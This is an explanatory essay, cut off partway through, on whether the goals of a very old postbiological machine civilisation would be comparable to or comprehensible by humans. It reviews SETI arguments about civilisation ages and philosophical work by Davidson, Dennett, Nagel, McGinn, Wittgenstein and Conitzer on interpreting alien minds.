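# Would the goals and interests of a very old machine civilisation be comparable to ours?

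## What the question means and why it is asked

A postbiological civilisation is one whose dominant minds are artificial, whether living beings built those minds or slowly turned into them. Nobody has found a civilisation of any kind beyond Earth. But some astronomers and philosophers who think about SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) expect that if other civilisations exist, the oldest are postbiological and millions or even billions of years ahead of humanity. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 people who took this as a working hypothesis and tried to determine what signs of artificial minds operating on the scale of a galaxy might be visible through telescopes.

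The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astronomer Seth Shostak doubt that such a civilisation would take any interest in us. "Would you really cross the universe to interact with an ant?" Schneider asked in an interview with UConn Today, *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015). In Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots*, Shostak compared us to a goldfish, whose owner doesn't read books with it and doesn't particularly want to kill it. Schneider also doubts that aliens are quietly watching us from a distance, which astronomers call the zoo hypothesis. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), expected that the machines would not bother to send us messages but would keep studying young cultures like ours. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility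 that biological creators could train an AI to feel curiosity, in which case an interest in interstellar communication might outlast the creators.

People also disagree about whether anyone knows enough to have an opinion. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) treats the aliens of history and fiction as a mirror of human culture, and accepts that we may not be intellectually capable of understanding the goals of real ones. In her chapter *Alien minds* (2015), Schneider points out that people imagine alien minds from within human senses and habits of thought: "At best, we anthropomorphize; at worst, we risk stupendous failures of the imagination." (To anthropomorphise is to attribute human mental traits to something without adequate evidence that it has them.) Yet she told Motherboard her "gut feeling" is that aliens' goals are so different from ours that they won't want to contact us. If we know nothing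 about what a mind wants, we can't infer that it wants to leave us alone, any more than we can infer that it is friendly.

The prediction matters in practice because some people want to send messages to aliens. Shostak would like to beam the entire Internet into space. Schneider also thinks superintelligent aliens probably won't care, but opposes sending anything, arguing that even a one percent chance of harm is too high.

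### Three meanings of "incomparable"

People who say the goals of an ancient machine civilisation are "incomparable" with ours may mean any of three things, and the arguments for one are often poor arguments for another.

People who say that a machine civilisation's goals would not be comparable to ours may mean that the goals would be different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, which Schneider retells, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. No human being has that goal, but anybody can state it and predict a fair amount about the machine's behaviour from it, such as that it would seek out metal.

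They may mean that we could not understand or predict the goals. On this reading, we would be like a dog whose owner is filling in a tax return. The dog may learn that the owner will sit at the desk for hours, but it cannot learn what a tax is, however long it watches.

Or they may mean that no common measure would rank the goals against ours. Suppose an old civilisation wants to leave a star system undisturbed for ten million years to finish a measurement, and humans want to settle there. Even if each side fully understands the other, it might be that neither aim is better and that they are not equally good either. This relation is called strict incomparability.

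A machine's goals could be comparable to ours in some senses and not in others. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible, for example, is very different from human goals, but it is easy to understand, and most people would readily rank it below their own.

The technical vocabulary does little to clarify the question. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines incommensurable items as those that "lack a common measure", but notes that philosophers have used the word for loosely related ideas, some about rival scientific theories and others about values. Dick uses "Incommensurability Problem" in SETI for the possibility that alien minds may differ so much from ours that communication is impossible. His claim is about understanding, though a moral philosopher would take the term to concern value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable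 Values* adds that two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable, since a person can judge correctly that one is better without being able to measure how much better. Some comparisons fail because no standard applies to both items, as when someone tries to compare the tastiness of the number four and the colour blue. So anyone who calls two civilisations' interests incomparable also has to specify the respect in which they are comparing them.

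### Goals, minds and two kinds of curiosity

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. If a woman works overtime to buy a boat so that she can be at sea, being at sea is her final goal, and working overtime and buying the boat are instrumental goals. Outsiders usually see the instrumental goals first. If astronomers found a civilisation collecting the light of its star, they would learn that it wanted energy but very little about why it wanted it.

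Mental architecture is how a mind is organised to represent the world, store memories, form goals and choose actions. A human mind is tied to one body, and its memories fade and then die with that body. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Schneider notes that an AI, by contrast, could run in several places at once and keep backups of itself. Dick adds that a machine could pass all its knowledge to its successor. People expect a machine civilisation's goals to be strange more because of such differences than because of its age.

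"Curiosity" can also mean two things. A curiosity drive is a motive to find things out for their own sake, but an agent without one may still seek information because it is useful. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information, and measure it by how much the agent's expected result improves if it learns something before acting. Suppose a civilisation must send a mining fleet to one of two stars, one worth 100 units and the other 20, and cannot tell which is which. Guessing yields 60 units on average and looking first through a telescope yields 100, so looking is worth 40 units, minus the resources it uses. Looking is worth nothing if the fleet would go to the same star whatever the telescope showed.

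An agent with only the useful kind of curiosity would therefore study humanity only if something it might learn could change what it did. An agent with curiosity as a drive could study us without that reason. Schneider's remark about the ant assumes the useful kind, as her next question shows: "What could we offer superintelligent aliens?" But entomologists do cross oceans to study ants, even though the ants have nothing else to offer them.

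### Dick's argument for a postbiological universe

Dick's 2003 paper is the fullest statement of the case that the oldest civilisations are machines. Its first premise is that extraterrestrial civilisations could be several billion years old. The second is that technological civilisations last more than a century, and probably far longer. The third is that in the long run cultural evolution, meaning change in what a society knows and makes, overtakes biological evolution and produces minds far beyond biological ones. Dick concludes that if all three hold, most intelligence in the universe is artificial. He assumes that other civilisations exist, as most SETI researchers do for the purpose of searching.

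He did not offer this as a proof. He wrote of his reasoning about lifetimes that "none of this has the certainty of rigorous deduction", and Dick (2008), in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, conceded that the argument as a whole lacks deductive rigour. The evidence for the premises varies greatly in quality, so it is better to take them one at a time.

### How old could they be?

The astronomy is the strongest part of Dick's argument. He starts from a universe 13.7 billion years old and supposes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within roughly its first billion years. By then earlier stars had made enough heavy elements for rocky planets. Technology appeared on Earth about five billion years after the planet formed. If it took as long elsewhere, the first intelligence could have appeared about seven and a half billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy, whose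 oldest stars are younger.

The ages of planets also support this. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Choices* (2026) cites a 2001 result by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who put the median age of terrestrial planets at about 6.4 billion years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so on that estimate a typical rocky planet has existed for nearly two billion years longer.

Ray Norris's *How Old Is ET?* estimates the ages of civilisations rather than planets. It assumes that aliens live around Sun-like stars, that they take five billion years to develop, that such stars have formed at a steady rate for ten billion years, and that a civilisation lasts until its star dies. Norris concludes that the median civilisation is 1.7 billion years older than ours, and that the chance of detecting one less than a million years older is below one in a thousand. His median is a little puzzling, because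 a steady rate of star formation should spread the ages of living civilisations evenly between zero and five billion years, with a median of 2.5 billion, and he does not show how he reaches the lower figure. Either figure would support Dick's argument, although Dick used Norris's median as the lower end of a range of maximum ages, from 1.7 to eight billion years.

Norris also considered what might end civilisations early. Conventional models implied that a nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst, an even more violent stellar explosion, should sterilise a planet about every 200 million years. Life on Earth has lasted some twenty times that long. He reasoned that either the models are wrong and the billion-year estimate stands, or Earth has been so lucky that we are probably alone in the galaxy and will never detect anybody.

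The question assumes that some civilisations are much older than ours. That would be false if Earth produced a technological species unusually early. If evolution typically needs ten billion years to produce one and took only five here, there may be no older civilisations. Astronomers have observed planets older than Earth, but we can only extrapolate the existence of older civilisations from Earth's own history.

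### Do civilisations last?

A civilisation could have begun four billion years ago and ended a thousand years later. Norris's figure depends entirely on the assumption that civilisations don't usually end so soon, and the evidence for that is very thin. Dick acknowledges that the only data point is humanity, which has had radio for about a century. He estimates that an impact large enough to bring down civilisation might come every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions every few tens of millions. A society that spread into space could outlive those. He answers the objection that civilisations on Earth have risen and fallen every few centuries by saying that civilisation as a whole has kept going for five millennia.

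*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) models the lifetimes of civilisations statistically. It defines L as the time over which a civilisation produces technosignatures, which are signs of technology that astronomers could detect from a distance. It assumes that L follows an exponential distribution with mean τ and probability density (1/τ)e^(−L/τ). Under this assumption, most lifetimes are short, a few are long, and the risk of ending is the same every year. A civilisation that lasts twice as long offers twice the opportunity to be seen, so the paper weights the density by L. The lifetimes of *detected* civilisations then follow (L/τ²)e^(−L/τ), whose mean is 2τ, and their average age at detection is also double that of the whole population. Similarly, trees that live a thousand years may be one percent of all the trees that ever sprout in an old forest but ten percent of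 those standing on any given day.

Kipping and colleagues do not know the mean lifetime of civilisations, τ, so they allow any value up to a maximum and update only on how long humanity has lasted so far. They find that a detected civilisation is more likely than not to be older than ours if that maximum exceeds about 2.7 times our present age.

This result is neat but weaker than it sounds. If our age as a detectable civilisation is a century of radio, the ceiling need only pass 270 years, and "older than us" then means older than a hundred or so. In the paper's deliberately conservative case, where humanity sits at the median age, the ceiling is about 9.4 times our age and million-year civilisations are essentially non-existent. Selection makes detected civilisations older than average, but they can be ancient only if some civilisations last that long. The paper gives no obvious reason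 why the mean could not be billions of years, which is fair, but there is no other support for a mean that long. By the paper's account, the conclusion would reverse if civilisations became so much harder to detect as they aged that a longer life meant a *smaller* total chance of being noticed.

The rarity of civilisations is another reason to expect any that exist now to be very old. The Debrief's *The Nearest Alien Civilization Might Be Across the Galaxy* reports calculations by a team, including Manuel Scherf, that compared how long planets stay habitable with how long technology took to appear on Earth. For even one other civilisation to exist at the same time as ours, it would need to have lasted at least 280,000 years, and for ten to exist, each would need to have lasted more than ten million. The calculations don't show that any civilisation has lasted this long. If none lasts even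 280,000 years, then by the team's numbers no other civilisation exists now, and the premise that civilisations are long-lived fails, along with most of the reason for asking about their goals.

### From biology to machines

Dick's remaining premise depends on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, the idea that cultures change above all because societies try to preserve and extend their knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argues that knowledge gives a society a competitive advantage, so one that passes up the chance to become more intelligent puts itself at risk. Because brains improve slowly and skulls limit their size, the improvement eventually moves into machines.

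From this he derives a rough timetable, counted from when a civilisation enters the electronic computer age. For the first century it is biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may be a mixture of humans (or their equivalents) and machines, and after 1,000 years it is almost certainly postbiological. He assumes civilisations can last a billion years, so he estimates that only one in a million is biological at any time. That share depends on the assumed lifetime, and would be one in ten if a typical civilisation lasted 10,000 years.

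Schneider reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument, which Motherboard reports as her "short window observation". She argues that by the time a society can transmit radio signals, it is already close to upgrading its own biology. Shostak estimates that computers follow within fifty years of radio, and AI fifty to a hundred years after that. Schneider estimates in Nautilus that the whole transition "may take only a few hundred years". That is a tiny fraction of even a million years, so a civilisation picked at random from among the old ones will almost certainly have completed the transition. In the UConn Today interview, she limits the claim to the most advanced civilisations and to those that survive their technological maturity. She expects the first life we find to be microbes.

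On Earth, the machine-building part of Shostak's schedule has held up well. But Schneider's and Dick's arguments also require the machines, or people rebuilt as machines, to become the dominant minds, and no one has seen that happen anywhere. *Broadband Searches* lists two alternatives to a takeover: an AI that remains the helper of a biological species in control, and a long coexistence in which the interests of both still count. If either is stable, a very old civilisation might have a great deal of AI without being postbiological.

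Dick anticipated some of this in 2008, when he listed his assumptions: that intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, that machines can equal or surpass human intelligence, that cultural progress continues over the long term, and that postbiological minds do not undergo cultural evolution. Any of them could be false. He thought that over the centuries the Intelligence Principle would outweigh moral and legal restraints on AI. That is persuasive where a civilisation that holds back would lose out to rivals. But a civilisation with one government, alone in its planetary system, has no rivals and could keep its intelligence at the same level for as long as it liked.

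The assumption about postbiological minds matters most for their goals. Dick uses the Intelligence Principle both to argue that biological intelligence gives way to machines and to describe what those machines want, which is more knowledge, including knowledge of cultures like ours. But he also wrote in 2003 that postbiological minds would continue to evolve culturally. If so, a principle that he drew from human societies and their competition might have stopped applying to those minds long ago.

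### Sagan's communication horizon

Thirty years before Dick's paper, Carl Sagan suggested that older civilisations would have little to do with us, whether or not they were machines. In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973) he proposed a communication horizon. Civilisations far enough in our future would use technologies and know laws of nature that are inaccessible to us, and would "probably have minimal interest in communicating with us". He estimated that if the horizon lies about 1,000 years ahead, only about one in 10,000 of the galaxy's technical civilisations is within our reach, and the nearest of those is some 10,000 light years away.

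The horizon combines a claim about equipment with a claim about motives. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Michael Garrett, 2025) strengthens the claim about equipment with a model in which a civilisation's technology grows exponentially at a rate α, and our instruments can detect it only between a lower level, Kmin, and an upper level, Kmax. The civilisation is then detectable for a time ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α. Garrett takes the upper level to be a million times the lower, which is about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times. That is 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 500 if it doubles every 25 years, and 100 if it doubles every five years. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) gives a window of less than about 20 years for postbiological civilisations whose technology doubles in under a year.

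Sagan's guess of a thousand years falls within that range, which gives it some support, though the range spans a factor of a hundred. Garrett names several things that would lengthen the window: a society may choose to stop developing, physical limits may stop it, or an automatic beacon may keep transmitting for millennia after its builders have moved on to something else. Even without those exceptions, a short window would mean only that old civilisations are hard to see.

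The formula has no term for interest, and how long a civilisation stays visible to us does not determine whether it is interested in us. In his abstract, Sagan asserts that advanced societies would lack interest in us but does not derive this. He also allows for exceptions, since one of his two recommended search strategies was to point smaller radio telescopes at nearby galaxies and look for the very few advanced societies that might choose to use outdated equipment to announce themselves to newcomers.

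## Could a mind have goals we could never understand?

Sagan's horizon implies that we couldn't understand some of an older civilisation's physics. Other writers think we might also be unable to understand its goals, however long we studied it. Rakić and Katić (2025), in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, argue that human faculties are so limited that we may be unable to perceive or comprehend some minds, even some nearby on Earth. They support this mainly with a comparison to bugs and worms, which suffer the effects of human actions without ever perceiving humans as we perceive ourselves. Yet they also ask whether these beings would be morally better or worse than us, and the motives they consider, such as harming us for pleasure or recruiting humans to fight a rival faction, are ones we understand very well.

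The evidence on this question consists of arguments about what it takes to have a goal and what it takes to understand one. We could fail to understand a mind's goal in several ways. We might not recognise that it had a goal, or we might recognise that it had one but be unable to state it. We might also be able to state the goal without feeling its appeal. This last failure is common between people. Someone whose neighbour collects stamps may know which stamps the neighbour wants and predict which auctions he will attend, but still not see why anyone would bother.

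### Davidson on interpretation

The best-known case against wholly unintelligible minds comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he asked how an interpreter could work out what people mean and think from their behaviour alone, with no dictionary or shared language. The difficulty is that the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. His example, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), is a friend who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". (Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but differ in the position of the smaller mast.) The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use "yawl" to mean a ketch.

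Desires raise the same problem, because any behaviour will fit any goal if an observer is free to invent the beliefs behind it. A woman who carries an umbrella under a grey sky may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or she may want to get soaked and believe that umbrellas attract rain.

Davidson's interpreter holds people's beliefs steady while she works out what their words mean. She notes which sentences they accept as true, and in what circumstances. If they accept "es regnet" when it is raining and reject it when it is dry, she assumes they are right about the weather and takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. She combines many such guesses into a rough theory, then corrects it to allow for mistakes she can explain, such as those of a speaker with poor eyesight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the result as an empirical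 theory of a speaker, which one might build in the field or in line at the supermarket.

In philosophy, the principle of charity is the assumption that speakers are mostly right. It covers reasoning as well as facts. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a successful interpretation has to show the subject to be rational by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter can't choose to do without charity, because until she has matched the speaker's sentences with some of her own, she has not identified any belief that could be mistaken. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson wrote, and Avramides (2025) draws the same conclusion from his work in *Charity Goes Deep*.

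Suppose explorers find beings that make elaborate noises that nobody can translate. Davidson suggests that any evidence that the noises were untranslatable would equally be evidence that they were not language. He thought this argument was too quick as it stood, because it nearly defines a language as whatever we can translate. So he looked for another test that an untranslatable language might pass.

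An alien language might be untranslatable because it organises the world differently from ours. But organising means arranging particular things, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet, and anyone who can describe how two languages sort the same things has already translated much of both. Alternatively, the aliens' concepts might fit the facts without matching ours, which Davidson summarises as being "largely true but not translatable". He replies that we don't understand truth apart from translation. He relies on a requirement from the logician Alfred Tarski: a theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. For a language that nobody can translate, we have nothing to put after "if and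 only if".

This last step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who knows no Finnish can understand the claim that a Finnish chemistry textbook is mostly true, and can test it by watching whether Finns who follow the book produce the chemicals they wanted. Davidson could reply that somebody can translate Finnish. But the test doesn't use a translation, so people could apply it to a book from another star if they could watch its readers use it.

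A chain of translators seems to offer another way around Davidson's argument. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, but no English speaker could translate Plutonian. Davidson answers that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnian was translating anything, and might begin to doubt our translations of Saturnian. That is a fair point about how we would know, but it doesn't show that Plutonians have no thoughts. A machine civilisation that rebuilt itself many times could form such a chain. Each generation might understand the one before it, but the people who built the first could not understand the thousandth.

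Davidson's argument mainly affects whether we could recognise a mind's goals. We have evidence that a thing has goals only if we find at least some of what it does reasonable, given what it seems to believe. He does not show that we would find those goals appealing. To recognise the stamp collector's goal, his neighbours need to agree with him about what stamps are and where people sell them, but they don't need to like stamps.

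An interpreter also has to see what is going on around the speakers. Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, point out that finding patterns in someone's utterances, however coherent, is not enough to give the utterances content. Astronomers who picked up a signal from another star might find repeated units and rules for combining them but still not learn what any unit meant, because they could not see what the senders were dealing with. If they failed to interpret the signal, the most likely reason would be that they had too little evidence, rather than that the senders' minds were impossible to understand.

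### Must every mind be interpretable?

Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. To show that no such minds exist, he would also need the premise that an ideal interpreter could always discover what a mind believes and wants. In *Interpretivism*, the philosopher Alex Byrne finds this premise in the writings of both Davidson and Daniel Dennett, but no clear argument for it in either. The ideal interpreter is an idealised human, so the premise rules out by definition any believer whose language humans cannot interpret. Byrne treats this as a possible reason to reject the premise.

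He also offers an everyday counterexample. A man walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", gives no outward sign, and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. He believed there was a rabbit ahead, since he would have told a hunter so if he had met one a minute later. But he met nobody, and a complete film of his walk would not reveal the belief. A civilisation might similarly have goals that it has not yet had occasion to pursue.

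Davidson may not even have held the strong view. Byrne notes that in 1994 Davidson denied ever having argued that every language is open to radical interpretation, and Byrne reads him as having made an empirical claim about human languages. In the 1974 paper, Davidson had already warned against announcing that all speakers share one scheme of concepts, because if we cannot make sense of the claim that two schemes differ, we cannot make sense of the claim that they are the same. His work therefore gives little support to the expectation that aliens would think as we do.

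### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett, another American philosopher, tied goals to prediction. In *True Believers* (1981) he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett's "perverse claim" is that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this last way.

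Dennett's view does not give goals to everything, because attributing a goal to something has to help predict what it does. One could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the story doesn't help us predict anything. On this view, it also makes no sense to credit an ancient civilisation with a goal that could never help anyone predict anything it did.

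Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market atom by atom without ever thinking of humans as agents. Dennett argues that these Martians would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone cares to see it. A human might hear a wife's side of a phone call as she learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The human can then predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian has to calculate every turn of the car and every near collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

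We could miss Martians' patterns just as they could miss ours, so Dennett makes goals objective without guaranteeing that humans can find them. He still sees one reason for optimism, because beings who theorise and communicate must see themselves as agents. This claim is narrower than the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's view that aliens will think as we do, and it leaves open what these agents want.

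Dennett's rules for attributing desires are also less helpful with machines than with people. We start from the desires a system ought to have, and for humans he lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Several of these have no obvious counterpart in a machine. We usually need words to identify more specific desires. Nobody could tell from a man's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

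Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests that sophistication should make goals easier to identify. A simple thermostat's inner states could be about temperature, but the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, until for practical purposes only one was left. A civilisation that interacted with its surroundings in many ways would therefore have quite definite goals, provided that the interpreter could observe those interactions.

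Distance and size would make a mind's goals very hard to recognise. One of Byrne's objections to Dennett involves a believer so large that observers can see only small parts of him. The minds discussed at the Dyson Minds workshop might be like this. If two parts of a mind were 1,000 light years apart, a question and its answer would take at least 2,000 years to travel between them. Humans have had telescopes for little more than 400 years, so we could not yet have observed one full exchange. We might fail to recognise such a mind's goals even if they were simple.

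### Nagel's bat

People who think some minds are beyond our understanding usually start from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that if an animal is conscious, there is something it is like to be that animal. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which is unlike any sense of ours. A person can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in her mouth at dusk, but she learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does. Human concepts may never be able to capture what it is like for the bat.

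Nagel thought we could be compelled to accept that some facts about experience exist "without being able to state or comprehend them". In his example, Martians might be equally unable to conceive of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that it had no definite character.

His subject is experience, though, rather than goals. In his own example, we know that the bat wants the moth even though we don't know what it is like to home in on it by echo. Nagel accepts that we can ascribe hunger, fear and lust to bats in a general way. He also says a Martian without sight could understand lightning, because creatures can investigate it from many points of view. The same is true of moving a star or storing energy, so we could state a goal of that kind even if we had no idea what achieving it felt like. For most goals, then, the bat argument shows at most that we might not feel their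 appeal.

The argument supports a stronger conclusion if the goal is itself an experience. An old civilisation might spend the resources of a galaxy on one particular kind of experience. We could describe its goal only as "that experience, whatever it is", much as a man blind from birth might describe what a friend travels to see when the autumn leaves change colour. If machines have no experiences, which Schneider considered possible in her Nautilus essay, the argument doesn't apply to them.

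According to The Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat?*, Dennett thought outside observers could discover the most important features of a bat's consciousness. Nagel himself conceded in a footnote that imagination might go further than he had supposed. Some blind people detect nearby objects with clicks or taps of a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might form a rough idea of a bat's sonar. Nagel thought understanding between species was a matter of degree.

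### Nine-year-olds and cognitive closure

Nagel went further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He wanted readers to see human experience as one kind among others, including what The New York Review of Books called "kinds we may be unable to imagine". He also accused Davidson of idealism, the doctrine that what exists depends in some way on minds. In *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, the view Nagel attacked is that, necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. Counting as one of us means having mental capacities not significantly above or below Nagel's. Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, explains that Nagel objected to limiting reality to what minds like ours could conceive.

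Nagel's counterexample is a population whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they will never understand general relativity. If they were the only people in existence, space would still be curved. One of them who suspected that some truths were beyond them all would therefore be right. Anyone who replied, as Davidson would, that the suspicion made no sense would be mistaken. Nagel saw no reason to think that our position is different. There could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the nine-year-olds', and even if there are none, there may be things that only such beings would understand.

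This is a strong argument against the idea that we can conceive of everything that exists. It gives much weaker support to the idea of a mind we cannot understand at all, because nine-year-olds understand a great deal of what adults say and do. A boy of nine whose mother is a physicist may know that she wants to find out something about gravity, but he couldn't tell which experiments would help her. Similarly, we might be able to recognise an alien goal but describe it only crudely.

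The British philosopher Colin McGinn called this sort of limit cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that are closed to rats, and humans can grasp things that are closed to monkeys. McGinn thought it would be odd if nothing were closed to humans, and he proposed the property of the brain that explains consciousness as an example. Conscious Entities, a philosophy blog, suggests that Nagel's conclusions about bats must have partly inspired the idea.

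If closure applied to goals, a civilisation could want to bring about some property that we could never form a concept of. We might watch it work on a pulsar for a million years and still be unable to say what it was trying to achieve. Of all these arguments, McGinn's gives the clearest account of how a goal could be impossible for us to state. But it rests on extrapolation from other animals, which makes it likely that humans have limits but doesn't show where they are. Humans can also do things that monkeys can't, such as wonder what an electron is, or write down a question they only half understand and leave it to their successors.

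We might understand an old civilisation's final goal even if we couldn't understand much of its science. For example, its goal could be to stay alive, and it could do so using physics that no human will ever understand.

### Wittgenstein's lion

"If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), without explaining the remark. Some readers take him to mean that words get their meaning from the lives of those who use them, and that a lion's life is so different from ours that we could make nothing of its sentences. Others favour a milder reading, in which we could follow the lion's sentences but would not know what to make of him. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people.

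The milder reading fits the rest of the book better. Earlier, Wittgenstein imagines people whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, and says there is not enough regularity for us to call it a language. By that standard, a lion whose noises no one could translate would not be talking. Davidson argued something close to this two decades later.

Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he argued that we could understand a talking lion with the usual effort of translation, but that it would teach us very little about ordinary lions, because having a language would have given it a very different mind. He is surely right that we could understand some of what it said, since we already know that lions want to eat, sleep and protect their cubs. But we know this because lions are mammals like us, which a machine civilisation would not be. Wittgenstein thought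 that we interpret an unfamiliar language by relying on behaviour that all human beings share. A mind that has never been hungry, and that runs in several places at once, would share less of that behaviour with us than a lion does.

### Ants

All these arguments concern what we could understand of a greater mind, but nobody can give an example of a thought that no human could have. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by putting humans in the place of the greater mind and ants in ours. He is concerned with how people could instruct an AI far more intelligent than they are. In seven short fictional memoirs, he imagines humans who are devoted to doing what ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts.

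In one memoir, the humans are allowed to inform the ants but not to act for them. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways an ant could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, for reasons no ant can understand, but they are not allowed to use an antifungal drug. The colonies collapse in both memoirs.

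The memoir about anteater farms is the most worrying. The humans in it feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater that is threatening an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on an enormous scale and release them next to ants so that they can kill the anteaters. An ant that could interpret what it saw would conclude that the humans rushing to its defence wanted to protect it. This conclusion is reasonable given what the ant can understand, but it is wrong. Someone who understands only a small part of a mind may likewise be confident about its goal and still be mistaken.

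In another memoir, humans cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to keep safe some ants who don't know what a planet is. The ants could understand almost nothing the humans do, but they could easily understand the purpose. We should therefore be careful about inferring that a civilisation's goals are strange because its methods are. Even if it did things to stars that we couldn't explain, its reason might be one we could understand.

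A more advanced mind may also struggle to work out what a simpler one would want. In the last memoir, a human council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some of them off at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question is even meaningful, because ants that could understand such a choice would have to be different from actual ants.

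Conitzer assumes the size of the gap, so the memoirs can't tell us whether a similar gap would separate us from an old civilisation. Unlike ants, we can at least try to work out what an alien wants. He considers the possibility that humans, with language, culture and some help from AI, could come to understand anything significant, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As evidence of a limit he cites quantum physics, of which people still have no good intuitive understanding after a century. But physicists can state quantum theory exactly and use it to predict the results of experiments. They lack an intuitive feel for it, which is closer to not feeling the appeal of a goal than to being unable to say what the goal is.

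### How much could stay hidden?

Davidson's argument, if it works, is about minds of which we understand nothing. He accepted that translation can partly fail, and thought we can make sense of such failures when they are "local enough", because the successful translation around them shows us what has failed. His rule that we must count other people right in most matters if we want to understand them does not limit how many sentences we might fail to translate, because an interpreter can apply it only to sentences she has begun to interpret.

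Suppose humans exchange signals with a machine civilisation for several thousand years. They learn to translate one percent of what it transmits, which consists of warnings about supernovae, coordinates and requests to keep away from certain stars. The other 99 percent comes from the same senders and has the same structure. After long exchanges of these untranslated signals, fleets from widely separated systems arrive at one star at the same time, carrying parts that fit together. Humans would have good evidence that the signals meant something and that the fleets had a purpose, even if nobody could say what it was. Davidson's argument allows for a mind like this, because the translated one percent gives interpreters a starting point they would lack if translation failed completely.

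If people tried for a thousand years to understand a machine civilisation's purpose and failed, they would still not know that they could *never* understand it. We would expect the same failure whether the human mind was incapable of understanding the purpose or the problem was just very hard and someone would solve it in the following century.

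## Would advanced minds share our basic concepts?

We would have a better chance of understanding an old civilisation's purposes if it shared some of our concepts. In Davidson's account of interpretation, an interpreter starts from beliefs she shares with the speaker, such as that it is raining, and a speaker with no concept of rain can't hold that belief.

In the 1980s the British philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested picturing the disagreement in terms of a "space of possible minds". Every way of organising a mind is a point in this space, and similar minds lie close together. Even if the space is enormous and humans occupy very little of it, the minds that actually arise might be near one another. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, even though dolphins descend from land animals, because few shapes move quickly through water. If few ways of thinking work well, minds from different planets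 might also be similar. Nobody can yet measure how far apart two minds are, and *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that there is no unified framework for comparing natural, artificial and hybrid systems.

### Minsky's two principles

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that humans and aliens would think in similar ways and could therefore converse, as long as the aliens wanted to. He called his arguments for this "very weak", but they are unusually specific.

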